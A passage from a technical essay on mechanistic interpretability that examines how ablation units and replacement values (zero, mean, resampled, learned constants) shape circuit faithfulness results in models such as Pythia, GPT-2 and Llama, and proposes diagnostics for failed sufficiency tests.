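If a circuit is a list of edges, the experimenter should test it by ablating edges. If the circuit also specifies the token positions where those edges matter, the experimenter should ablate edges separately at each position. Miller and colleagues state this rule, one of the few in this area without a good counter-argument. Testing an edge circuit by ablating nodes keeps connections that the circuit leaves out. For example, Wang and colleagues specified which heads feed which in the indirect-object circuit, but tested it by ablating heads. Their test kept the direct edges from the previous token heads to the name movers, even though those edges are not in the circuit.

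Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how much this can matter, using their circuits for a copying task in five Pythia models. They searched for circuits on five sets of prompts that differed in how common their tokens were, and took the edges shared by the circuits for all five sets as the core. They then ran an edge-level test, which kept only the core's own edges, and a source-level test, which kept every outgoing edge of any node with at least one edge in the core. They describe the source-level test as the standard practice.

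In Pythia-1.4B, the largest model, the core got 12% of answers right in the edge-level test and about 97% in the source-level test, a difference of 85 percentage points, compared with 22 in the smallest model. The gap can be so large partly because Pythia-1.4B has over 80,000 edges among about 400 heads and MLP blocks, an average of about 200 outgoing edges per node. In a source-level test, including one of a node's outgoing edges in the circuit restores all the others.

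The 85 points apply to a core that is incomplete by design. The full circuits for Pythia-1.4B already reached about 88% accuracy in the edge-level test, so a source-level test could have added at most 12 points. More seriously, the source-level test could not distinguish the full circuit from a fragment that fails by itself. The same mistake can make a circuit look more necessary than it is, because ablating whole nodes also removes edges that the circuit does not include.

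A path, which is a complete chain of edges from input to output, is an even finer unit. Testing paths separates two routes that share an edge, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so researchers can rarely test them all.

Token positions raise a similar issue. The claim that a head detects a repeated name at the second "John" is more specific than the claim that the head is involved somewhere in the prompt. A test that keeps the head active at every position can support only the broader claim. Bayat Makou and colleagues made one decision per edge for all positions, and they state that their results do not rule out differences between positions. Applying one decision everywhere is convenient when prompts have different lengths and no position has a fixed role.

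### What each replacement value removes

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that overwriting an activation can harm a model. Deletion removes information the activation carried about the prompt. Spoofing inserts misleading information. The replacement may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or it may clash with the remaining activations and produce a combination that never occurred in training. Only harm from deletion shows that the part was doing something useful. Zero-ablation removes all the information the activation carried but can cause severe spoofing, which the other replacement values are meant to reduce.

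Mean-ablation removes information that varies across the reference set and keeps information that is constant. If the reference set consists of indirect-object sentences with random names, a head's average activation doesn't identify a particular name, but it can still indicate that the next word should be a name. If the reference set is ordinary web text, the average mostly loses that information too. When Miller and colleagues presented their results online, a commenter objected that "mean ablation" is underspecified without a dataset, and the researchers agreed.

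The experimenter must also decide whether to average separately at each token position. Wang and colleagues did, which preserves information about a token's place in the sentence. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a study of backup heads, pools all positions of 96 prompts into one average. Every position then receives the same replacement, so the ablation also removes information about position.

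**Resample-ablation** replaces an activation with the one from another prompt. This deletes the differences between the two prompts and keeps what they share, but it also inserts information specific to the other prompt. Miller and colleagues saw this in a Pythia 2.8B circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablation can remove the information about the athlete and reduce accuracy to chance, 33%. Resampling reduced it to 0%, because the inserted activations pushed the model towards a particular wrong sport.

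The difference between the two methods is easier to see in symbols. Let $f(x, y)$ be the output when the circuit reads prompt $x$ and the rest of the model holds the replacement activations $y$. Mean-ablation computes $f(x, \mathbb{E}[y])$, the output for an average replacement. Resampling computes $f(x, y)$ for one particular $y$. The same commenter suggested that both are cheap approximations to

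$$\mathbb{E}_y[f(x, y)],$$

the average output over all the replacements. If the model were linear, averaging first or last would make no difference. Attention and neurons are not linear, so it does. An experimenter can get closer to the third quantity by running each prompt with several resampled replacements and averaging the outputs, at the cost of more computation.

Replacing an activation with one from a paired corrupted prompt removes only some of the information about the current prompt, because the two prompts share most of their words. Li and Janson call this a partial ablation. An activation from a randomly chosen prompt would contain no information about the current one. The shared words reduce spoofing, because the replacement is more consistent with the model's other activations, but they may also help the model answer. Researchers also have to design the pairs, which is easy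 for sentences with interchangeable names but may be impossible for a more general behaviour.

**Noise.** Some researchers add random noise to the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) and use the resulting activations as replacements. They use the reference set only to choose how much noise to add. This noise leaves part of the original signal in place and can push activations far from their usual range. Li and Janson tested it on GPT-2 XL with facts such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris. The average probability of the right answer fell from 30.6% to 12.3% when they added noise to the subject's embeddings, and to 8.7% when they replaced those embeddings with a learned constant.

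They then restored the original activations of five consecutive attention layers at a time, to see which layers recovered the answer. With noise, the best group of layers recovered 20.2% of the lost probability, while groups in the middle of the model averaged 7.0%. With the learned constant, the contrast was much sharper, at 42.6% and 1.7%. *Conditional Co-Ablation* instead uses noise to replace the original activation entirely, drawing a random one with the same mean and spread, which removes all information about the prompt.

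**A learned constant.** Optimal ablation replaces a part's activation with the constant that does the least damage. For a part $A$ and prompts $X$ from a task, the constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathcal{L}(M_A(X, a),\, M(X))\big],$$

where $M(X)$ is the full model's output, $M_A(X, a)$ is the output with $A$ fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart they are. Li and Janson find $a^*$ by starting from the task mean and adjusting it by gradient descent.

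No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage on average than $a^*$. The expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from many constants, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them, which is the loss from $a^*$. Because $a^*$ carries no information about the prompt either, any extra damage under zero-, mean- or random resample-ablation must come from spoofing.

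This extra damage was large on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. For the median head or MLP block, the loss under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss under mean-ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling from a random task prompt, and 11.1% of that under zero-ablation. It was 88.9% of the loss under paired resampling, which supports the view that well-designed pairs cause relatively little spoofing when the experimenter ablates one part. The gap between optimal ablation and paired resampling was wider for whole circuits. At 1,000 edges, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than the best under paired resampling and 62% lower than the best under mean-ablation.

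Optimal ablation has its own bias, which favours the circuit in a sufficiency test and counts against it in a necessity test. In a sufficiency test, it replaces everything outside the circuit with the constants that help the circuit most, so a failure is strong evidence that the circuit is not sufficient. In a necessity test, it minimises the damage from removing the circuit, so a large loss is strong evidence that the circuit is necessary. Like a task mean, the constants also preserve anything that is the same across the task. The experimenter fits them to a set of prompts, so the final score should come from other prompts.

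### The replacement value partly defines the task

There need not be one correct value that the others approximate. Miller and colleagues show why with a toy model, a tiny transformer that a program called Tracr compiled from written instructions, so its mechanism is fully known. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". If two of the first four characters are "x", for example, it outputs 0.5 at the fourth.

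An MLP block near the input marks which characters are "x", and an attention head in the second layer averages those marks. Another edge runs directly from the input to this head. The head uses that edge only to get the position of each character, which it needs to average over the right ones.

Suppose we ablate the direct edge by resampling. The replacement comes from a different string, but the third character of one string has the same position as the third character of any other. The head therefore receives the same position information as before and the output does not change, so the edge is dispensable. If we set the edge to zero instead, the position information disappears and the model fails, so the edge is necessary. Both results are right, because zero-ablation requires the circuit to supply position information itself, while resampling leaves that information in place. Replacing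 the edge with its mean would give the same result as resampling if we averaged separately at each position, but averaging over all positions together would destroy the information.

This difference had already affected evaluations of circuit-finding methods. The developers of ACDC, a widely used automated search, tested three search methods on this model and another compiled one. They defined the correct circuit as the edges needed under zero-ablation, although all three methods searched by resampling or an approximation to it. The methods appeared to miss part of the circuit. After Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit as the edges needed under resampling, and adapted two of the methods to work on edges instead of nodes, all three recovered it perfectly.

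The same choice arises with the indirect-object circuit. If the circuit should include whatever makes GPT-2 small expect a name, the replacement has to remove that expectation, so zero or a mean over ordinary text will work. If the circuit only needs to choose between the two names, a mean over similar sentences is better. Two researchers who choose differently may find different circuits without either being wrong.

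### How the 87% moved

The best-known faithfulness score is 87%, the share of the logit difference that the indirect-object circuit kept. In 2024, Miller and colleagues reran the test behind it. The original test ablated nodes, kept each circuit node only at its specified token positions, and replaced ablated activations with their means over sentences with three different names. Changing these and other details moved the score considerably.

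| Change to the test | Effect on the share recovered |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Rises to nearly 150% |
| Use resampled activations instead of means | Falls, though for edges the difference could be chance |
| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Falls |
| Average over more sentences to compute the means | Rises |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Rises substantially |
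| Use only prompts in which the repeated name comes first | Higher than with the other name order |

Some combinations gave individual prompts scores above 100% or below 0%. A score near 150% is worse than 87% because it is further from the full model's 100%. The 87% was a correct result for the nodes, but the original claim concerned particular connections between them. The test that matched this claim most closely ablated edges and distinguished between token positions, and its median score was well over 100%.

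The number of sentences in the mean had an unexpected effect on the result. Miller and colleagues could reproduce the 87% by averaging over about four sentences. They suggest that such a small average still carries traces of particular names and pushes the model towards particular wrong answers, much as resampling does. Averaging over more sentences cancels those traces.

The order of averaging matters because a prompt's percentage can be extreme when the full model's logit difference is small. Suppose the model's differences on two prompts are 1 and 7, and the circuit's are 2 and 6. Averaging the differences first gives 4 for both, so the circuit recovers 100%. Calculating each prompt's percentage first gives 200% and 86%, which average to 143%. Both calculations are valid, but the first hides that the circuit differs from the model on both prompts.

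There is no general correction for these effects. Taking token positions into account raised the score of the indirect-object circuit, but it sharply lowered the score of the circuit in a small model that completes Python documentation.

Newer models are also sensitive to the choice of replacement. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) evaluates circuits by replacing the activations outside them with activations from paired corrupted prompts. With mean activations instead, its circuits for completing documentation in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B score 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scores 0.92. Circuits that still score well when the replacement changes generally keep most of the model's edges. This suggests that the choice matters more as the experimenter ablates more of the model, and so matters most for small circuits.

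Bayat Makou and colleagues obtained a similar result by adding edges to the shared core of Pythia-1.4B. The added edges came from circuits for only one of the five sets of prompts, and they raised accuracy by 76 percentage points under resampling, 14 under mean-ablation and 0.4 under zero-ablation.

Some conclusions depend less on the replacement value. Li and Subramani ran their main experiments with zero-ablation and reached the same conclusions with mean-ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tested two ways of finding backup heads in GPT-2 small under four replacement values, scoring each from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). The usual method, which ablates one head at a time, scored from 0.60 with zeros to 0.75 with means. A method that ablates heads in combination scored at least 0.94 with all four values. Researchers can therefore design some tests so that the replacement value hardly affects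 the result, but they need to try several values to check that it doesn't.

### Means or paired prompts

The most contested choice in practice is whether to replace a removed part's activation with its mean over a broad reference set or with its activation on a paired prompt. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) argue for the mean in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. The OpenAI team studied models trained on Python code, with nearly all weights set to zero to make their circuits easier to read.

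One task was to work out whether a variable holds a set or a string. The prompt might create a variable named `current` as an empty set and mention it again later. The model then has to continue with `.add`, which works on sets, and not `+=`, which extends a string. To do this, one attention head first copies the variable's name to the place where the code creates the set. A second head, at the end of the prompt, then uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type.

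In each pair of prompts, the type differs but the variable name is the same. Suppose the claimed circuit leaves out the head that copies the name. Paired resampling replaces this head's activation with its activation from the other prompt, which contains the same name, so the copying still works and the incomplete circuit passes. If the activation is instead replaced with its mean over the training data, which contains no particular name, the same circuit fails. Gao and colleagues report that paired resampling made good scores much easier to obtain in early experiments, but that they found the circuits unsatisfying when they examined them.

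This is a stronger version of the earlier point that an experiment detects only what differs between its two prompts. A researcher who knows about the name-copying step can design more pairs in which the name differs. Gao and Gao did something like this when they swapped labels in one experiment and sentences in another, and each swap revealed a different part of the mechanism. But with this approach the researcher must think of every kind of information the circuit uses, which isn't necessary when using a mean over ordinary text.

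Replacing an activation with its mean can give it a value the model never produces. For example, one neuron in the OpenAI models is positive after a double quotation mark and negative after a single one. If the two cases were equally common and equally strong, the mean would be zero, which corresponds to neither. Other parts of the model might respond to such a value in ways that reveal nothing about how the model normally works. "Causal Scrubbing", which introduces a stricter method that replaces activations only with values from real inputs, also argues that means can change measured performance unpredictably and remove variation that the model depends on.

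Gao and colleagues reply that an unnatural value outside the circuit matters only if the circuit depends on that part of the model, and that it should then usually hurt performance. On this view, mean-ablation may make a good circuit look bad but will seldom make a bad one look good. As a further check, they run the necessity test by ablating the circuit itself, and performance collapses. They concede that drawing replacement values from the training data would be a stricter test, and that it was much harder for their circuits to pass.

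Disturbing a model at random usually does harm, but the search that produces a circuit does not choose its disturbances at random. It tries ablating many sets of parts and keeps a set that scores well. In a discussion of the post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, one commenter argues that in a large model this can produce almost any result with very few nodes. The search can ablate important parts whose effects happen to cancel, so that the model still gives the right answer but for the wrong reason. The commenter reports similar behaviour in other work on pruning models, and recommends ablating parts randomly instead of removing a fixed set completely, since a cancellation that depends on exact values should not survive random variation.

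This objection seems right for circuits found by optimised search. It applies to learned constants at least as much as to means, because learned constants give the search more values to tune. It is less serious for a circuit that researchers assembled by hand and tested once. Paired resampling is also incomplete, because it would still miss the name-copying head. The two methods fail in different ways, so a circuit that passes both has better support than one with a higher score on either.

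### Matching the test to the question

The experimenter should write down the claim before choosing a unit and a replacement value, because the claim largely determines both. The sufficiency and necessity tests should then use the same unit and replacement value.

| Question | Unit to ablate | Replacement value |
|---|---|---|
| Which broad regions of the model does the task rely on? | Heads and MLP blocks, at all positions | Mean over many prompts from the task |
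| How does the model use one particular piece of information, such as which name repeats? | Heads split into queries, keys and values, at the positions in the claim | Activations from paired prompts that differ only in that information |
| Do these particular connections produce the behaviour? | Edges, at the positions in the claim | Activations from paired prompts, then a mean over the task |
| Can the circuit do the whole task, including recognising what kind of answer is due? | The finest unit in the claim, such as neurons | Mean over ordinary text |
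| Is everything outside the circuit irrelevant? | The same unit as the claim | Activations from many random prompts, averaging the outputs |
| What is the least damage that removing the circuit could do? | The same unit as the claim | Learned constants, scored on prompts not used to fit them |

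## Why setting activations to zero makes working circuits look insufficient

Zero-ablation, which sets a part's output to zero, is the easiest ablation to run because it needs no reference prompts or stored activations. The remaining parts still take that zero as an input value, often one they rarely or never received in training, because the model did not learn its task with most of its parts switched off. A sufficiency test replaces almost the whole model, so a circuit that does its job can fail the test because of the zeros it receives from the ablated parts.

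### What zero removes

We can split any activation into its average over a reference set and its variation around that average:

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x).$$

Only $\delta(x)$ depends on the prompt $x$. Mean-ablation removes $\delta(x)$ and keeps the average $\mu$, while zero-ablation removes both. Later parts of the model were trained with $\mu$ present and may depend on it. For example, a neuron that should respond only to strong inputs has a threshold suited to inputs that include $\mu$. Without $\mu$, it may respond to every prompt or to none.

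Suppose a model sorts prompts into class A and class B, with equal numbers of each, and answers A whenever its final score is above zero. A circuit adds 3 to the score on class A prompts and 1 on class B prompts. The rest of the model subtracts 2 on every prompt.

| Run | Score on class A | Score on class B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3 − 2 = +1 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 100% |
| Rest of the model mean-ablated | 3 − 2 = +1 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 100% |
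| Rest of the model set to zero | +3 | +1 | 50% |

Mean-ablating the rest of the model changes nothing, because its contribution is a constant −2, which equals its mean. Zeroing it makes both scores positive, so the model always answers A. The circuit still separates the classes by 2 points, as in the full model, so the 50% accuracy is not evidence against the claim that the circuit tells the classes apart. It does refute the claim that the circuit classifies prompts on its own, because the circuit cannot supply the −2.

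The choice of metric can hide this failure. Suppose the score is the logit of A minus the logit of B, and in the full model the right answer leads by 1 on every prompt. With activations outside the circuit set to zero, the right answer leads by 3 on class A and trails by 1 on class B. If the classes are equal in size, the average lead is still 1, so the average logit difference gives 100% faithfulness even though accuracy is 50%. If three quarters of the prompts belong to class B, the average lead falls to 0 and accuracy falls to 25%.

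### Rescaling and accumulation

In a real transformer, a missing constant also changes the normalisation that precedes each read of the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B, the model studied in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, divides each entry of the vector by

$$\sqrt{\epsilon + \tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i r_i^2},$$

where $r_i$ are the $d$ entries and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Take a vector with only two entries, where the circuit has written a 3 and the rest of the model a 4. The divisor is about 3.54, so later parts read the circuit's entry as 0.85. If we set the 4 to zero, the divisor drops to 2.12 and they read 1.41. The circuit wrote the same number both times, but its signal is now two thirds stronger. A neuron with a threshold of 1 would stay off in the full model and switch on in the test.

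Mean-ablation also changes the divisor, but usually by less when the averages make up much of the vector. The search method in the Llama study treats the divisor as fixed when it estimates each neuron's importance, although the final tests run the real normalisation. Such a search cannot account for the rescaling that its circuit will undergo in a sufficiency test. The studies discussed below did not measure rescaling separately from the other effects of zeroing, so its share of the damage is unknown.

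These distortions are an example of what Li and Janson call spoofing, and they add up because a sufficiency test replaces so much of the model at once. In Pythia-1.4B, the average circuit that Bayat Makou and colleagues found keeps 2.8% of the edges, or about 2,300. Their sufficiency test ablates the other 78,000, while the necessity test ablates only those 2,300. In the sufficiency test, the circuit's early parts read a distorted stream and write distorted outputs. Its later parts receive those outputs and also lack the constants that their own surroundings would normally supply. If each of 24 layers preserved 95% of a signal, only 29% would reach the end.

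Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar accumulation of errors in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*. They approximate a weight matrix by the product of two matrices whose entries are mostly zero. Replacing one matrix in GPT-2 small this way barely changed how well the model predicted text. When they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices, the small errors built up and the model's loss rose to 3.90. Readjusting the nonzero entries lowered it to 3.44. Setting activations to zero disturbs a model much more than these approximation errors do, and a sufficiency test includes no such readjustment.

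### Three replacement values in five models

The most direct evidence comes from the copying circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues. Each prompt has five words, then a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. In the corrupted version, random words replace the final five. The circuit search used activations resampled from these corrupted prompts. The researchers then also tested the finished circuits with mean- and zero-ablation, without searching again.

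| Model | Edges kept | Accuracy, resampled | Accuracy, mean | Accuracy, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 31% | 42% | 41% | 13–61% |
| Pythia-160M | 12% | 92% | 60% | 2–25% |
| Pythia-410M | 4% | 96% | 38% | under 0.5% |
| Pythia-1B | 9% | 93% | 43% | under 0.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3% | 88% | 15% | under 0.5% |

(The mean-ablation figures include an extra set of prompts with very rare words. The two ranges under zero-ablation come from testing each circuit on prompts with words of a different frequency.)

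The intact models from 160M upwards get at least 93% right. Their circuits look nearly sufficient when activations outside the circuit are resampled, but when those activations are set to zero, the circuits of the three largest models look as if they contain nothing relevant.

The fall happens in two stages with different causes. A paired corrupted prompt shares its first sixteen tokens with the clean one. Because this type of transformer reads only backwards, the activations at those positions are the same in both prompts, and resampling leaves the complement intact there. The complement can then help process the first appearance of the pattern, including the target word. Mean-ablation removes that help, so some of the drop in Pythia-410M from 96% to 38% may occur because the circuit was never sufficient by itself.

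The further drop, from 38% to almost nothing, comes entirely from removing the averages. Neither a mean nor a zero carries any information about the current prompt, so the circuit has the same prompt information in both tests. The researchers averaged separately at each token position, so the averages preserved positional information as well as the constants that keep later parts of the model in their normal range.

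Mean-ablation can also understate what a circuit can do. The core shared by the circuits for all five sets of prompts scored 51%, 42% and 12% in the three largest models under resampling. Under mean-ablation, it scored at most 0.5% in those models but 28% to 32% in the two smaller ones. The core is incomplete by design, and the search selected its edges under resampling, which favours resampling over any other replacement value. If a circuit fails only under zero-ablation, that suggests the missing averages are the cause, but if it also fails under mean-ablation, the circuit may lack something it needs.

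Bayat Makou and colleagues also found some support for the accumulation account. When they kept every outgoing edge of the included nodes, and so zeroed far fewer edges, accuracy in the three largest models was between 35% and 90%. But the restored edges may also carry information about the target word, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the recovery comes from having fewer zeros.

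The researchers repeated the experiment on subject-verb agreement, where the model chose between "is" and "are" after a subject and a second noun of the opposite number. Under resampling, the circuits kept 90% to 94% of the full model's accuracy on average. Under zero-ablation, they chose the right verb on only 33% to 51% of prompts, no better than guessing. Scores below half could mean that the damaged model sometimes makes the verb agree with the nearer, wrong noun.

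A test that pushes every score close to zero can also hide real differences between circuits. Under resampling, each copying circuit did 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points better on the kind of prompts used to find it. This advantage disappeared under zero-ablation, and the paper takes this as a sign that resampling had created it. In the three largest models, though, accuracy was so close to zero that no advantage could have shown. The Pythia-160M result is more informative. Adding the edges specific to one set of prompts raised accuracy by 12.7 points both on that set and on the others. The paper is more careful about the agreement task, where it notes that an effect can be significant under one ablation and not under another without the two disagreeing.

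### Zeroing attention heads in Llama

*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues, 2026) tested setting activations to zero on ordinary text instead of artificial prompts. The aim was to adapt a model to languages with little training data by updating only the attention heads that matter for a task. The researchers looked for heads that Llama-3.2 models use to label Indonesian texts as negative, neutral or positive, then tested these heads on Indonesian and four related languages: Acehnese, Buginese, Javanese and Minangkabau. The circuits had on average 63 of 512 heads in the 1B model and 53 of 672 in the 3B model. The researchers left the MLP blocks intact.

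For comparison, the researchers kept the same number of heads from three other groups: heads their method scored near zero, heads it scored lowest, and random heads outside the circuit. The table gives the share of the full model's accuracy that each group retained, averaged over the five languages.

| Heads kept | 1B, mean | 1B, zero | 3B, mean | 3B, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 89% | 57% | 91% | 64% |
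| Scored near zero | 61% | 44% | 62% | 70% |
| Scored lowest | 60% | 47% | 61% | 52% |
| Random, outside the circuit | 62% | 55% | 62% | 52% |

In the 1B model, the circuit beat random heads by 27 points under mean-ablation but by only 2 under zero-ablation. A researcher who ran only zero-ablation would have concluded that the search had found nothing special. But zeroing the circuit itself reduced the model's accuracy by 35%, compared with 19% for the random heads and 4% for the heads scored near zero.

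In the 3B model, the heads with scores near zero retained more performance than the circuit did. Yet the model lost only 5.6% of its accuracy when those heads were zeroed, compared with 16.0% when the circuit was zeroed. Nur'aini and colleagues suggest that redundancy, or the removal of interfering heads, could explain why the near-zero heads retained so much. They treat the necessity test as more informative than the sufficiency test when activations are set to zero.

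Their results give some direct support to the idea that zeroing removes interference. Keeping the near-zero group retained 62% of accuracy when the other heads were set to their average outputs and 70% when they were set to zero. The retained heads were the same in both cases and neither replacement carried information about the text, so the average outputs of the other heads must have been interfering with this group.

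The reversal is limited evidence, partly because the retained share of accuracy does not subtract correct guesses, which make up about a third of answers when there are three labels. The near-zero group's best result was 93% on Buginese, but random heads also kept 78% of accuracy there under mean-ablation, so the full model may barely beat guessing in that language. On Indonesian, which the researchers used to find the circuit, the circuit stayed ahead under zero-ablation, by 57% to 47%. The researchers had also pruned the circuit using mean-ablation scores, which favours it in the mean-ablation results.

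### Rankings that survived

Zeroing activations does not change every result. Yan and colleagues tested whether their sparse matrices give smaller circuits than a transcoder, a separately trained network that approximates an MLP computation using more readable features. In GPT-2 small, they replaced the output matrix of the ninth layer's MLP block. They ranked the units of each replacement by estimated effect on a task, kept the top few, and counted the nonzero connections needed to reach a given score.

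The main experiments used mean-ablation. A repeat of the test used zeros instead, with the same rankings and sets of units. A sparse decomposition needed 12,303 connections to retain the full score on a task about which year comes later, while the transcoder needed 184,320. The sparse decomposition with the lowest count also came first on the indirect-object task, on completing documentation and on choosing a pronoun's gender. It approximated the original matrix slightly less well than the versions in the main comparison, but its advantage was far too large to be due to the replacement value.

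However, this was a mild use of zero-ablation because it zeroed units in only one matrix. Every other attention and MLP matrix worked normally and could make up for much of the loss. Under mean-ablation, another version of the method retained 96% of the documentation score with only three units. Three units can't complete documentation on their own, so the rest of GPT-2 was responsible for most of that score. The result shows that a comparison between methods can hold up when the replacement value changes, but it doesn't show that a circuit covering the whole model would.

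The neuron study of Llama 3.1 8B comes closer to such a test, because it ablated neurons throughout the model. It repeated its subject-verb agreement experiments with zeros. Individual neuron activations still gave smaller circuits than the other ways of dividing the model, and the same method of estimating importance was still the best. But these results are again only rankings, and in the 3B model that Nur'aini and colleagues studied, even the ranking changed. A ranking is most likely to hold when zeroing harms all the candidates about equally, and researchers can only establish that by running both tests.

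### When zero gives the higher score

Mean ablation can also make a circuit look insufficient when zeroing does not, the reverse of the example at the start. Suppose a circuit adds +1 on class A prompts and −1 on class B prompts, and another part P adds +5 on class A and nothing on class B. The full model scores +6 and −1, so it is always right. P's average output is +2.5, so mean-ablating P gives scores of +3.5 and +1.5, and accuracy drops to 50%. Zeroing P gives +1 and −1, and accuracy stays at 100%.

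Here the mean is the unnatural value, because P never outputs 2.5 but outputs zero on half the prompts. Many neurons and learned features resemble P, since they are inactive on most inputs and strongly active on a few. Zero can be a reasonable "off" value for them even where it is a poor one for an attention head, whose output is rarely zero.

Pythia-70M also had a case where zeroing more of the model raised accuracy. Under resampling, which keeps activations in the rest of the model realistic, adding the edges specific to one set of prompts to the shared core raised accuracy on that set by 12 points. Under zero-ablation, adding the same edges lowered it by 11.5 points. Neither result alone shows whether the edges help or hinder copying in the intact model.

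### Testing a circuit and searching for one

The mirror example also shows how a search using zero-ablation can end with a smaller circuit than one using mean-ablation. When the search zeroes P, the first part is enough on its own, so the search stops there. When it mean-ablates P, accuracy falls to 50%, so it has to keep P as well. In the original example, zero-ablation gives the larger circuit, because the search must also keep the part that supplies −2, which a search using mean-ablation can leave out.

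Testing a fixed circuit with zeros is different from searching for a circuit with zeros. The Pythia circuits came from a search in which everything outside the candidate circuit had resampled activations. Resampling preserved the constants that those outside parts supplied, so the search could drop a part whose only job was to supply one. Zeroing everything outside the finished circuit then removed all these constants together. The collapse shows that circuits found under resampling do not transfer to zeros, but not that a search under zeros would have failed, since Bayat Makou and colleagues did not run one, and Yan and colleagues also kept their rankings fixed.

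A circuit search that used zero-ablation would probably choose different parts. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, Li and Janson ranked heads and MLP blocks by how much damage ablating them caused under each method, then compared each ranking with the one from paired prompts. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.59 for zero-ablation, 0.83 for both mean-ablation and random resampling, and 0.91 for learned constants. Paired prompts are not a perfect standard, but the lower correlation for zero-ablation suggests that zeroing changes which parts look important as well as how important they look.

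The neuron study matched its search to its test more closely. For texts without a paired prompt, it estimated each neuron's importance from the effect of gradually reducing its activation to zero, then tested the resulting circuits with both mean and zero ablation. Researchers who report a small circuit found using zeros should also give its score under other values. The circuit may be small because the search found the relevant parts, or because it found a set that works well only when the other parts are set to zero.

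### Diagnosing a failed sufficiency test

A circuit may fail under zero-ablation because it lacks parts that the behaviour needs or because the zeros broke it. The steps below are meant to tell these cases apart. They are based on the evidence above, not on a published protocol, and each uses the same circuit, prompts and metric as the failed test.

1. Repeat the test with mean activations, with activations from random prompts, and with activations from paired prompts if suitable pairs exist. If the circuit passes with means and random prompts, it has enough information about the prompt, and zeroing the averages caused the failure. If it passes only with paired prompts, it probably relies on information that both prompts share, and the failure may be real. If it fails with every value, it is probably incomplete.

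2. Set growing fractions of the complement to zero, adding parts in several random orders, and do the same with means. Suppose the −2 in the first example came from twenty parts that each add −0.1. Accuracy would stay at 100% while the experimenter zeroed the first nine and fall to 50% after the eleventh, whichever parts those were. A sudden drop therefore need not mean that the last part zeroed was special. If the drop comes at about the same fraction in every order, small losses are accumulating. If it always follows the removal of one particular part, that part may belong in the circuit.

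3. Remove each activation's average and keep its variation. To do this, run the full model on the prompt, subtract the average from every activation in the complement, and use the differences as replacement values. The table shows how this completes the set of tests.

| | Variation kept | Variation removed |
|---|---|---|
| Average kept | Full model, $\mu + \delta(x)$ | Mean-ablation, $\mu$ |
| Average removed | This test, $\delta(x)$ | Zero-ablation, $0$ |

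The complement still varies with the prompt as before, so if the model fails this test, losing the averages is enough to break the behaviour. In the first example, the constant part has no variation, so its replacement value is zero and accuracy falls to 50%. If the model passes both this test and mean-ablation but fails when the complement is set to zero, it can tolerate losing either the averages or the variation, but not both.

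4. Refit a shift and a scale on the output scores. If $s$ is the score under zero-ablation, choose $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta$ so that $\alpha s + \beta$ best matches the full model's score on one set of prompts, then measure accuracy on another set. In the first example, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = -2$ restore 100%. The shift compensates for missing constants at the output, and the scale compensates for a change in the final normalisation. A task with many possible answers needs one shift for each answer.

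The refit needs a control because adjusting two numbers can turn a very faint separation between classes into high accuracy, although it cannot create a separation that is absent from the scores. The experimenter should apply the same refit to random sets of parts that match the circuit in size and type. If those sets recover equally well, the result provides little evidence about the circuit. A failed refit is also inconclusive, because a missing constant in an early layer can destroy information that no adjustment at the output can restore.

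If a circuit passes when the other activations are replaced with their means or with values from random prompts, fails when only the averages are removed, and recovers after a refit that does not rescue random sets, it can fairly be described as sufficient when the rest of the model supplies its average activity. This is a weaker claim than unconditional sufficiency, but saying "the circuit failed" would be misleading. For the Pythia experiment, only the mean and resampled versions from step 1 are available, and the circuits in the larger models did only moderately well with means. Those circuits were probably missing some useful parts, and the zeros also stopped the remaining parts from working.

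### When zero is the right choice

Zero-ablation is the right test when the claim is that the circuit works without the rest of the model, for example when someone wants to run it as a small model of its own or present it as a complete program for the task. The discarded parts then supply nothing, not even their average activations, so the claim is false if the circuit depends on those averages. In the compiled model that outputs the share of characters that are "x", zeroing the direct edge from the input correctly showed that the circuit needs position information from somewhere.

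The claim should state what remains in place besides the circuit. The experimenter might keep the model's learned biases, which are constants stored in the weights, and would normally keep the normalisation steps. In the first example, the circuit fails as a stand-alone classifier but passes when a stored constant of −2 is added. The experimenter can legitimately add that constant as long as they count it as part of the circuit.

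If a circuit is meant to work with all other activations set to zero, the search for it should also set them to zero, and the final score should be measured on new prompts. A circuit that passes has produced the behaviour without any contribution from the rest of the model. It may still fail to do so in the intact model, where a part that the test set to zero could interfere with it.

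## Telling real necessity from general damage and hidden backups

A necessity test can give a false positive because removing any large or central set of parts damages a model, so accuracy on a task may collapse even when those parts have no special connection to it. The test can also give a false negative if the remaining parts compensate for the loss, since accuracy then stays high even though the intact model relied on the circuit. General damage and compensation can occur in the same run and partly cancel, so the score alone isn't enough to detect either, and each requires separate experiments.

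### Matched random controls

To estimate general damage, researchers ablate a matched random control. This is a random set of parts from outside the circuit, with the same number of parts of each type. If the circuit has 20 heads and 5 MLP blocks, so does the control. Li and Subramani count only the damage beyond what the control causes:

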